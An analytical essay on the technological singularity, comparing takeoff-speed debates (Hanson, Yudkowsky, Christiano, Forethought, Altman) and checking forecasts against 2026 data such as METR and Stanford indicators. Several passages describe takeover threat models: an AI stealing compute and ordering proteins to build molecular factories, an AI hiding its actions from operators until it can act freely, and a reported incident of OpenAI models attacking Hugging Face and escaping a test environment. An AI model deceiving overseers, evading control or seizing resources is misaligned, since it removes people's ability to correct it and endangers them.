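The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, but Hanson counts it as sudden because it took much less time than the farming economy needed to double. By the same standard, a five-year transition now would also be sudden. The same change might look like a jump to a historian comparing eras and a smooth curve to an economist reading monthly figures.

If growth in the next era were again 60 to 250 times as fast, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson gives a week to a month, which is faster than his own factors imply. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to what came before, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. Two years after that, it might have grown a million-fold.

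Two transitions are a small sample, and nobody kept records during the first. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson proposed checking his model against the past, because it implies that the capacity of forager societies grew fairly smoothly, but he conceded that the data are poor.

Hanson's account of what could start a new era does not depend on the pattern of past eras. Most inventions, including writing and the computer, did not change the growth rate of their era, because an economy has so many parts that improving one does little for the whole. Even radical nanotechnology, he argued in IEEE Spectrum, would mainly reduce the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than a tenth of American output. But wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace workers would affect almost everything. Hanson thought the best chance of building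 one within a century was to copy a human brain into a computer. His singularity does not require superintelligence, because the copies would not have to be smarter than people. Factories can make a computer much faster than parents can raise a worker, and he thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate.

Max More had imagined a machine that arrives suddenly but changes the world gradually. Hanson also described the reverse, in which machines improve steadily until they become good enough for a great many jobs at once. Suppose a machine worker costs $100,000 a year, the price falls by 20% every year, and a person costs $50,000. After three years the machine costs $51,200, and hardly anyone buys it. A year later it costs $40,960, and every employer with that kind of work has a reason to switch, so the labour market changes abruptly even though the price has kept falling at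 the same rate.

The physicist Eric Chaisson also places advanced machines in a long series. According to Eden, Chaisson traces the evolution of galaxies, living things and aeroplanes with a single quantity, roughly the energy flowing through a given mass each second. He expects superintelligence to be another evolutionary leap but sees no reason to think it "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems".

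Hanson and Chaisson both describe a series of great steps, but Hanson calls several of them singularities, while Chaisson counts as a critic of the idea. Their disagreement is partly about the word. Chaisson has a good case against treating superintelligence as unique, since there have been other great steps, including the origin of life. But a step can be part of a series and still be abrupt for those who live through it. Farming, for example, was one of several steps, and farmers soon made up most of the world's population.

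### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff at length in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. According to AISafety.info's summary, both expected very fast change eventually. Yudkowsky thought it would be discontinuous and local, because one system would improve itself and outpace the rest of the world. Hanson expected a more gradual process, spread across many projects.

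Yudkowsky restated his case in 2013, describing an AI that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals far more computing power, without waiting for a new chip factory. By the time these quick gains run out, the AI is intelligent enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories and much faster processors.

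He also sketched a rival scenario, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. In it, any single AI is tiny beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so the world's research contributes far more to AI than any system's work on itself. Growth speeds up gradually as machine labour gets cheaper, until the economy takes between a month and a year to double, and people have some chance to react.

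The answer depends largely on how intelligence improves. If it grows through thousands of small, specialised advances, most will come from outside any one project, so no project can get far ahead alone. If a few general insights account for most of the growth, whoever finds them first could keep them secret and get far ahead. Neither man could show in 2008 which was true.

Yudkowsky's scenario also contains a slow step, because each round of experiments takes 72 hours. An AI that needs three rounds to get its molecular machinery working waits nine days. If it needs a thousand rounds, one after another, it waits more than eight years, however fast it thinks. His timetable works only if thinking can replace nearly all of the experiments.

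### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano revived the gradual view in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in the debate, though Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Christiano made the question measurable by predicting a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. The smooth economy in the table would count as a slow takeoff because its output more than doubles between the end of year 2 and the end of year 6, and doesn't double within a single calendar year until year 9.

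Paul Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still very powerful. He expects developers to put these intermediate versions to work because they are competing to make AI useful. He suggests that AI might raise economic growth to something like 50% a year, and that growth of 100% would follow some years later.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have had far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science or build machines, so a small change in the brain could greatly increase that ability. Developers, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful, and the qualities people deliberately work on tend to improve steadily.

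In 2021 Yudkowsky answered that a small technical difference can decide whether a system works at all. The prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer did not make the same flights more slowly. Likewise, an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would still have a reason to behave, but would be free to act once it could hide them all. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year, with no years of 50% growth, until some system crossed such a threshold and killed everyone within seconds. He accepted that institutions slow everything down, much as More had argued. He pointed out that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay was bureaucratic. But he concluded that weaker AI would barely affect economic output, and that nothing would slow down a system able to get around the institutions.

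Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that companies measure and sell. It is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to produce, such as evading human control, because by his account of evolution such abilities can change abruptly. The economy could therefore take off gradually while people lost control of a system suddenly.

The term "slow takeoff" has also caused confusion. If intermediate systems transform the economy well before superintelligence arrives, a slow takeoff may bring upheaval sooner than a fast one. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is far off, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

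### Three explosions and the chip industry

How sudden Good's feedback loop could be depends partly on what the machines improve. Forethought distinguishes three loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training methods, data and ways of using computing power. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research done by companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

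Forethought expects AI to take over software research first and chip production last, with the earlier feedback loops still running when the later ones begin. It therefore describes three types of intelligence explosion, each relying on more of these loops than the one before.

| Type | What AI has to improve | Role of the existing chip industry | Longest delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
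| Software | software alone | has already made the chips | about three months to train a new model | about 50% |
| AI technology | software and chip designs | its factories make the new designs | many months to make enough new chips | about 75% |
| Full stack | software, chip designs and chip production | AI and robots run and expand it | years to build a factory | about 90% |

The last column gives the chance that, once AI does all the relevant work, each advance comes sooner than the one before. It leaves out human obstacles such as regulation and war, so the real chances are lower. Progress accelerates only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where AI supplies all the effort and its effort grows in step with the quality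 of the software, a figure of 1.2 means each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, the low end of the range, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, so progress slows.

Forethought also estimates how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. It measures progress in effective compute, computing power adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it. Better software could multiply this by about ten trillion, better chips by a further million, and building more chips on Earth by another hundred thousand. If the recent relationship between effective compute and ability continued, the software gains would equal about four leaps the size of the one between OpenAI's language models GPT-3 and GPT-4.

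The delays make a takeoff within days less likely, although developers can improve a trained model in much less than three months. The more an explosion depends on the chip industry, the less sudden and local it becomes. A software explosion would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If chip technology had to improve too, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. A full-stack explosion might favour countries with a large industrial base and permissive rules, such as China and the Gulf states.

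A software explosion could also happen without a break in Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip might keep doubling at its usual pace while the ability of the systems running on those chips rose sharply.

### The gentle singularity

Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, published three months after Forethought's report, describes the same three loops without naming them. He expects AI to help researchers find better algorithms and perhaps new kinds of computing hardware. He suggests that once people have built the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, the robots could dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip plants and data centres.

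Altman writes that "the takeoff has started", although people still die of disease and robots do not yet walk the streets. As evidence, he says that current systems are smarter than people in many ways and that some scientists report being two or three times as productive as before. This evidence is thin if a takeoff starts from roughly human-level AI. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon in Altman's essay to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, the claim that the takeoff has started depends on a self-improvement loop that Altman himself called "larval".

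Altman's singularity is smooth, but it could still be fast. He considers what would happen if AI let people do a decade's research in a year or a month, which is 10 or 120 times as fast. If the whole economy sped up 120-fold, Hanson would call it a new era, since 120 lies between his figures of 60 and 250. Altman also expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He calls the singularity gentle mainly because of how it would feel to live through it. People were amazed when AI wrote a beautiful paragraph and soon wondered when it would write a novel, and he expects later wonders to become routine in the same way. This example shows how quickly people get used to a new tool, but it is weaker evidence of how they would react to losing their work.

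The essay's critics focused on its reassurances. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats it as a serious attempt to inform and persuade, starting with a title that makes superintelligence sound manageable and even mundane. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be.

Altman does attach conditions. He wants developers first to solve the alignment problem, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating too much of it in any one person, company or country. If they fail at either, gradual progress will not prevent the harm.

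### The declarations of 2026

By July 2026 Altman had gone from saying that the takeoff had started to saying that we were in the singularity. "This is the moment," he added in the interview, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. The word "moment" is hard to reconcile with a gradual singularity, because it suggests that people have just crossed a threshold, whereas a period, as in Kurzweil's definition, can last for decades. Altman also said that he was thinking about what comes next for the first time in more than a decade, as if superintelligence were nearly settled.

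Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances in AI, including the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. He did not say what he meant. In November, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he announced the singularity together with superintelligence, so by then he was using the word as Vinge did, for the arrival of superhuman minds, but without Vinge's claim that we cannot foresee what happens afterward.

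Brian Jackson, the analyst who disagreed with Altman in July, had a third meaning in mind. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping the test environment would be only one part of the singularity. He also required independence from people, which the models lacked because OpenAI had been able to shut them down. A machine that surpassed every human mind but did as it was told, like the docile machine Good hoped for, would not meet his definition. Altman and Jackson could therefore agree on every fact about the incident and still disagree about whether the singularity had begun.

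The same article attributes to Kurzweil the idea of an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. But Kurzweil denied any rupture in the curve and made forecasts well beyond 2045. The description fits Vinge's stronger statements much better, and attributing it to Kurzweil makes Altman's smooth curve look more original than it is.

### A correction or a change of subject

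The best argument for calling the gentle singularity a correction is that suddenness was never essential to the idea. Good gave no rate of growth, and by 1998 Vinge allowed that the transition might be gradual. If superintelligence arrives along a smooth curve, those who expected a jump will have been right that it was coming but wrong about how, much as Le Verrier correctly predicted that Neptune existed but misjudged its distance. Christiano's smooth takeoff would still remake the world within years. Altman also still expects superhuman machines and a feedback loop, and he writes that in some important ways the 2030s will probably be "wildly different from any time that has come before".

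The argument that the subject has changed starts with what the machines are for. Vinge said that a superhuman machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Altman describes "a brain for the world" that is personalised, cheap and easy for everyone to use. He compares the coming changes to the changes in work after the Industrial Revolution, and says a farmer of a thousand years ago would think that many of us have fake jobs. Hanson would accept the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which he counts as a singularity. But Vinge predicted the end of the human era, so a future in which people keep working and use the machines as tools is not a gentle version of what he predicted.

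The first case is right that superintelligence does not need a break in the trend, and a forecaster who insists on one may miss it. But smooth progress is no reason to expect that people will still be in charge, or that they will live in the 2030s much as they did in the 2020s. Altman expects familiar lives because people adapt and care more about one another than about machines, and because developers may solve alignment. A jump would leave less time to adapt and to solve alignment, but even decades of smooth progress would not guarantee either. Altman still uses the word "singularity", but his prediction about what happens to people is different from Vinge's.

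## Why a shifting definition is hard to test, and how the predictions have fared

In 2009, Eden's research group examined the critics of the singularity and could not decide whether they were right. Eden recalled that many of the critics' objections were valid, but that it remained unclear which arguments they were attacking. Anyone who compares the predictions with events has the same trouble, because people can't show that a forecast failed unless they agreed beforehand on what it predicted.

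### How a changing definition protects a claim

Evidence for a modest claim can end up being counted as support for a bold one. In 1998 Hanson separated two claims that people had conflated. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI may well appear if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge, however, claimed that it would appear within a few decades and then transform itself and the world within a few years. Vinge had allowed for a slower transition, but Hanson replied that this only showed that Vinge was reasonable and gave no reason to expect the fast one.

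Suppose a reader gives the modest claim a 50% chance of being true and thinks that, if it is, the bold claim has a 10% chance. The bold claim then has a 5% chance overall. If a new result raises the modest claim's chance to 90% but has no bearing on speed, the bold claim's chance rises only to 9%. A reader who uses one word for both claims may not notice that the bold one is still unlikely. Musk made a similar leap in November 2026, from one impressive mathematical proof to superintelligence in general.

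Proponents can also drop part of a claim when it becomes hard to defend. In 1998, for example, Vinge retreated from an unknowable future to one that is merely harder to understand. But *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), the notes for a talk, returned to the strong version, calling events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Vinge probably didn't intend to mislead critics, since he had admitted that his intuition still favoured the strong version. Still, when the definition shifts like this, no objection applies to it for long. Bostrom's question of what to say if only part of the prediction comes true also becomes easy to answer, because whatever doesn't happen can be excluded from the definition afterwards.

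The claim that nobody can imagine what follows the singularity has a different problem, because it doesn't specify an outcome to look for. A golden age, an empty planet and a world much like ours would all fit it equally well. A detailed forecast written now would count against the claim if it proved right after superhuman minds arrived, but that would be too late for anyone deciding whether to prepare. It might even be hard to say when the singularity took place. In the notes for an earlier talk, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge described a soft takeoff as a transition lasting years, whose exact beginning and end people might dispute.

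### Testing each version separately

One could reply that scientists often change the meanings of their terms. Nineteenth-century chemists used "atom" for something that nobody could divide. After the physicist J. J. Thomson discovered the electron, a piece of the atom, in 1897, physicists kept the word but stopped using it to mean something indivisible. They did not conclude that atomic theory was untestable. By the same reasoning, people can test Good's, Vinge's and Kurzweil's versions of the singularity separately.

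This reply is right about most of the meanings. But physicists said openly which part of the old model of the atom had failed, and the new model made bolder predictions, such as the exact colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Vinge's 1998 revision weakened his prediction, because a future that is merely harder to understand is compatible with more outcomes than one that nobody can know.

Testing any one version requires a quantity, a way to measure it, a threshold and a date. Von Foerster's population formula had all four, so everyone could see long before its predicted date of 13 November 2026 that it had failed. Forecasts of the singularity usually give a date but few of the other details.

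### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil against the calendar

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, but none did. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but only at chess, and Good's definition covered all intellectual activities. He also expected computers to reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, but ordinary processors first ran at that speed in 2000.

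Someone who gives events a 51% chance should expect to be wrong almost half the time, so a single miss does not make Good's forecast unreasonable. The miss also does not refute his argument about the intelligence explosion, which concerns what happens once the machine exists.

In *Technological singularity*, Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years, or by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is still four years away.

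Whether Vinge was right depends on what counts as greater-than-human intelligence. He accepted intelligence amplification as a route to it, and he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If that counts, greater-than-human intelligence existed before he wrote the paper, and his predicted window began too late. In 2007 he required beings that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". As of November 2026, no system meets that standard, because the best models still do worse than people at some kinds of judgement. By this definition, the thirty-year forecast has failed, but the window is still open.

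Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is also still ahead. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the rules of the bet, three judges each spend two hours interviewing the machine and several human volunteers. Kurzweil could win and still be wrong about human-level AI, since a machine that can hold a convincing two-hour conversation might not be able to run a laboratory or a household.

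Kurzweil's forecast for the price of computing is easier to check. The formula he published in 2001 gives about 5 × 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale that January for $1,999, performs about 10^14 calculations per second at standard precision, according to the company's figures. That is about 5 × 10^13 for $1,000, which the formula predicted for late 2015, so the card is about nine years behind. The most generous count, which uses very coarse arithmetic suited to AI models, puts it about five years behind. Kurzweil did not specify how precise a calculation has to be, so either count is defensible. By both counts, the price of computing has fallen more slowly than his double exponential requires.

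### Vinge's signs of approach and of failure

Vinge also named signs to watch for beforehand. In his 1998 replies, he thought the best clue would be how people built large systems. If they kept treating this as software engineering, using deterministic methods with fixed steps, he would bet on the law he had invented, under which software barely improves as hardware does. If they turned to non-deterministic methods like those of biology, he thought the singularity was probably coming, and that in ten or fifteen years animal terms might best describe the most powerful systems. He thought people would accept some animal unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they had when they relied on real animals.

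This prediction did well. Ten to fifteen years after 1998 is 2008 to 2013, and deep learning had its breakthrough around 2012. Training a network fits his description better than writing its rules would, though the chips and training programs still come from ordinary engineering. The symptom concerns only the method, so it would look the same if trained networks stopped improving before they reached Vinge's superhuman minds.

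Another of his symptoms was that the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists, engineers and business people. At Anthropic, researchers use the company's models mainly as assistants, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported, and they told METR that AI advances their work more by helping them than through fully autonomous contributions. Each researcher may therefore accomplish more, but the company still needs researchers. There are signs that autonomous work will soon matter more, so this symptom may be starting to appear.

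Vinge's remaining symptom was technological unemployment that was true and persistent, rather than jobs moving from one sector to another. If machines were permanently replacing workers, output per hour of human work should rise quickly, but for a long time it did not. Kurzweil granted in his 2024 book (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*) that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s, and he called this a great economic mystery.

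Economists disagree about whether that has changed. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025. On this account, productivity follows a J-curve, dipping while firms reorganise around a new technology and rising afterwards. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the pattern across sectors looks more like a routine adjustment. Firms had kept workers on in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, but it recovered slowly, and they were now letting those workers go. Even if the optimists are right about productivity, one good year cannot show that unemployment will last.

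In his 2007 talk, Vinge described what people would see if no singularity came, a period he called the Age of Failed Dreams. Software engineers would still write the software, and projects designed to exploit better hardware would fail too badly for money to hide it. A bug in a fully automatic air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point at once. Buyers would lose interest in faster chips that nobody could use properly, and Moore's law would end for lack of demand before chips reached any physical limit. People would have superb entertainment and enormous databases, but not the software to make use of them. In 2040, elderly enthusiasts would be asking what had happened to the singularity.

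Little of this has happened. Vinge had also suggested in 1993 that hardware performance might begin to level off in the early 2000s. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) reported that individual chips may have been speeding up less, but that parallel computing and better software appeared to make up for it. The speed of the fastest supercomputer rose by 82% a year between 2007 and 2016. Demand has also held up. Information-processing equipment is back to the share of American business equipment it last had in the early 2000s, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators last updated in July 2026.

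When he gave the talk, Vinge still considered the singularity the most likely outcome, barring catastrophe. His warning signs have not appeared, which slightly supports his view. But he described only one way for the singularity to fail. Software could also keep improving and selling well for decades without surpassing people at everything, and none of his signs would reveal this.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

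Nordhaus defined "singularity" in economic terms and compared the definition with data. In his version, advances in information technology push the economy past a threshold, which he set at growth of 20% a year, after which growth keeps rising. Cheap computing alone does not push the economy that far, because people need food as well as electronic output, and production also needs labour, energy and materials.

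In his model, the result depends on how easily information capital (computers, software and the like) can replace those other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative price changes by 1%. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers, an elasticity of 1.25 means firms use about 14% more machines per worker, so machines take up a larger share of their spending. With an elasticity of 0.8, firms use only about 9% more, and the share falls. In the first case, the fastest-improving input's share of the economy gradually approaches 100%. In the second, labour becomes the bottleneck and further progress in computers hardly matters.

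Nordhaus ran a simulation with a fixed supply of labour, an elasticity of 1.25, and capital that became 10% more productive every year. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were rising by 200% a year, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital. In the long run the growth rate in this model itself grows exponentially, so output follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's price curve, and remains finite at every date.

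He tested the model on American data that mostly end between 2012 and 2015. The Stanford lab later kept only three of his six tests, so the table shows both sets of results.

| What should precede a singularity | What Nordhaus found | His result | Stanford's result, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | elasticity close to 1, on an uncertain side of it | ambiguous | dropped |
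| Productivity growth rises | a peak in the 1950s, then 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative | neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive, but 80% only around 2100 | strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | a slow fall in the ratio since 1960 | negative | dropped |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of capital | a slow rise | positive, but over a century away | one strong, two mild |
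| Official figures miss large productivity gains | no broad sign of such gains outside information technology | negative | dropped |

Nordhaus also examined whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which would speed up overall growth. Across 89 kinds of spending since 1929, the share spent on those goods shrank slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

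Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* was harsher, counting four of the six predictions as having the wrong sign, though Nordhaus's own table has three negative results and one ambiguous one. Nordhaus (2021) is the journal version of the paper, but the data described here predate today's language models, so they are weak evidence about 2026.

His estimate of a century also assumes that capital's share will keep rising slowly at a constant pace. Believers reject this assumption because an approaching singularity would make the rise speed up. In his own simulation, growth takes decades to become extreme, so a test on early data could easily fail to detect the coming acceleration. His results are still evidence against the claim that the acceleration was already visible in 2015.

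*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) weakens the first test further. In its model, companies collect data as they produce, and the data make their capital better at tasks that people now do. More data or more capital alone gives only finite growth, but each increases the other, and together they make output infinite in a finite time. Nordhaus's model required capital to replace labour easily from the start, but here the two can begin as poor substitutes, so an elasticity of substitution below 1 today would not rule out a singularity later.

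### What Stanford counts as evidence

In July 2026, two of the Stanford tracker's twelve indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. The neutral indicators included growth in output and in both measures of productivity, the quantities that an economic singularity is about.

To classify an indicator, the lab fits a trend to its history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and simulates how it might have moved if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A recent value higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one above 80% counts as mild. Six of the twelve indicators passed the 80% mark, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. However, the six are not independent, since three concern computers and software.

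This method also counts an old trend as evidence if it continues. Capital's share of income has risen for decades, and the lab rates it as strong evidence because it has kept rising. This fits Kurzweil's kind of singularity, in which the trend goes on, but it does not show the break in pace that Good expected.

The lab explained why it dropped three of Nordhaus's tests. Two were too hard to measure regularly. The third was the ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus expected to rise before a singularity. The lab argues that it should eventually fall, because each unit of capital would produce ever more. So in 2017 a falling ratio was evidence against a singularity, and by 2026 it could be evidence for one. The lab may well be right, but the change shows how much a verdict can depend on the definition, even with careful, quantitative tests.

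The lab also changed the event its tracker is meant to detect. In an earlier edition, this was a "takeoff", defined as explosive growth driven by AI. In the current edition, it is a "transformation" at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster, with automation-driven growth as the main example. The twelve indicators stayed the same. An economic change could now meet the definition without producing explosive growth, so anyone comparing the two editions has to check which event each one uses.

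### Measuring the machines in 2026

Economic statistics react slowly, so people who expect an intelligence explosion prefer to measure AI systems directly. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year.

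The longest tasks in the collection limit how long a horizon the measure can estimate. If the longest takes a person ten hours and a model can do nearly all of the tasks, the model's horizon might be twenty hours or two hundred. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the collection.

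Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics because a computer can check them. It is much harder for choosing a research direction, where results take years to appear. Deciding what to study next is part of designing a better machine, so this weakness is directly relevant to Good's argument.

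Equal steps on METR's scale are not equally difficult either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady line on the plot may include stretches where progress was easy.

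Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He found that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than any test a computer can mark. At OpenAI, the time horizon, here the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. His evidence counts against treating the time horizon as a measure of general ability, but it does not show that the models are failing to improve on METR's tasks.

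In 2026, METR studied the speed-up at Anthropic, with its researchers working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them information about training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. According to Infobae, they concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of test results gave a figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

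If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI's 80% share of the increase is about 0.7. On this simple reading, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI and at 1.9 times with it. This is good evidence that AI is now speeding up AI development, which is the first half of Good's feedback loop. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave much larger figures for their own work, up to 12 times, but METR treated these as very weak evidence. People answered the polls with little thought, and a speedup in one person's work does not mean an equal speedup for the company.

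Good's explosion also requires the speed-up to keep growing. If AI doubles the pace of research once and the pace then stays there, progress is faster but still exponential. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), by the blogger thezvi, collects estimates of the speed-up that seem to show such growth. The estimates were at least 1.5 in the documentation for one Anthropic model, 1.7 in the documentation for a later model, and 1.9 from METR, all within about six weeks. But METR's figure is higher than the previous one because it includes newer, unreleased models, and the range of uncertainty is much wider than the differences between the estimates. The rise could reflect the start of an explosion or better information about a single speed-up.

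People outside Anthropic cannot settle the matter. thezvi concedes that the public models alone could also fit one sudden jump with otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

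The index, which thezvi identifies as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores on many tests into one number. METR warned that such an index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. A doubling in points per year also depends on how Epoch spaces the points, as Hutter's chess scores showed. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. He and METR were therefore mostly describing different companies, and both could be right.

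These measurements all concern machines or the economy, so they can't test claims about transcendence. If a model could do a year's work unaided, that would not show that a copied mind is the same person as the original, or that people would be better off leaving their bodies. People could still live and die as they do now in an economy that grew by 20% a year. Altman's claim that we are in the singularity is no easier to test, because he named no measurement that would prove him wrong.

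### Where each meaning stands

| Meaning | What would confirm it | What would refute it | Where it stands in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's turning point | human life stops continuing in any form we know | nothing, because it has no date | untestable as Ulam reported it |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | AI does the research, and each advance comes sooner than the last | AI does the research, and advances still take longer and longer | twentieth-century date wrong; a likely speed-up at one company, but no proof of a growing one |
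| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge) | a mind that surpasses people in every intellectual and creative respect | for the date, no such mind by the end of 2030 | not here yet; models remain weak at some kinds of judgement |
| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | after superhuman minds arrive, earlier forecasts prove no better than guesses | earlier forecasts prove right in outline | no test before the event |
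| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | computing keeps to his price curve, and human-level AI arrives by 2029 | computing falls behind the curve, or 2029 passes without human-level AI | five to nine years behind the 2001 curve; 2029 still open |
| Finite-time singularity (von Foerster) | population follows the formula towards infinity | population falls far below the formula | refuted |
| Economic singularity (Nordhaus) | growth above 20% a year | AI does most work, and growth stays ordinary | no decisive evidence |
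| Inflection point (Extropians, Modis) | major advances come further and further apart | major advances keep coming faster | disputed, because people choose different milestones |
| Transcendence (Moravec) | a working upload, for the technical part only | proof that no machine can do what a brain does | no present measurement bears on it; observation cannot settle identity or worth |
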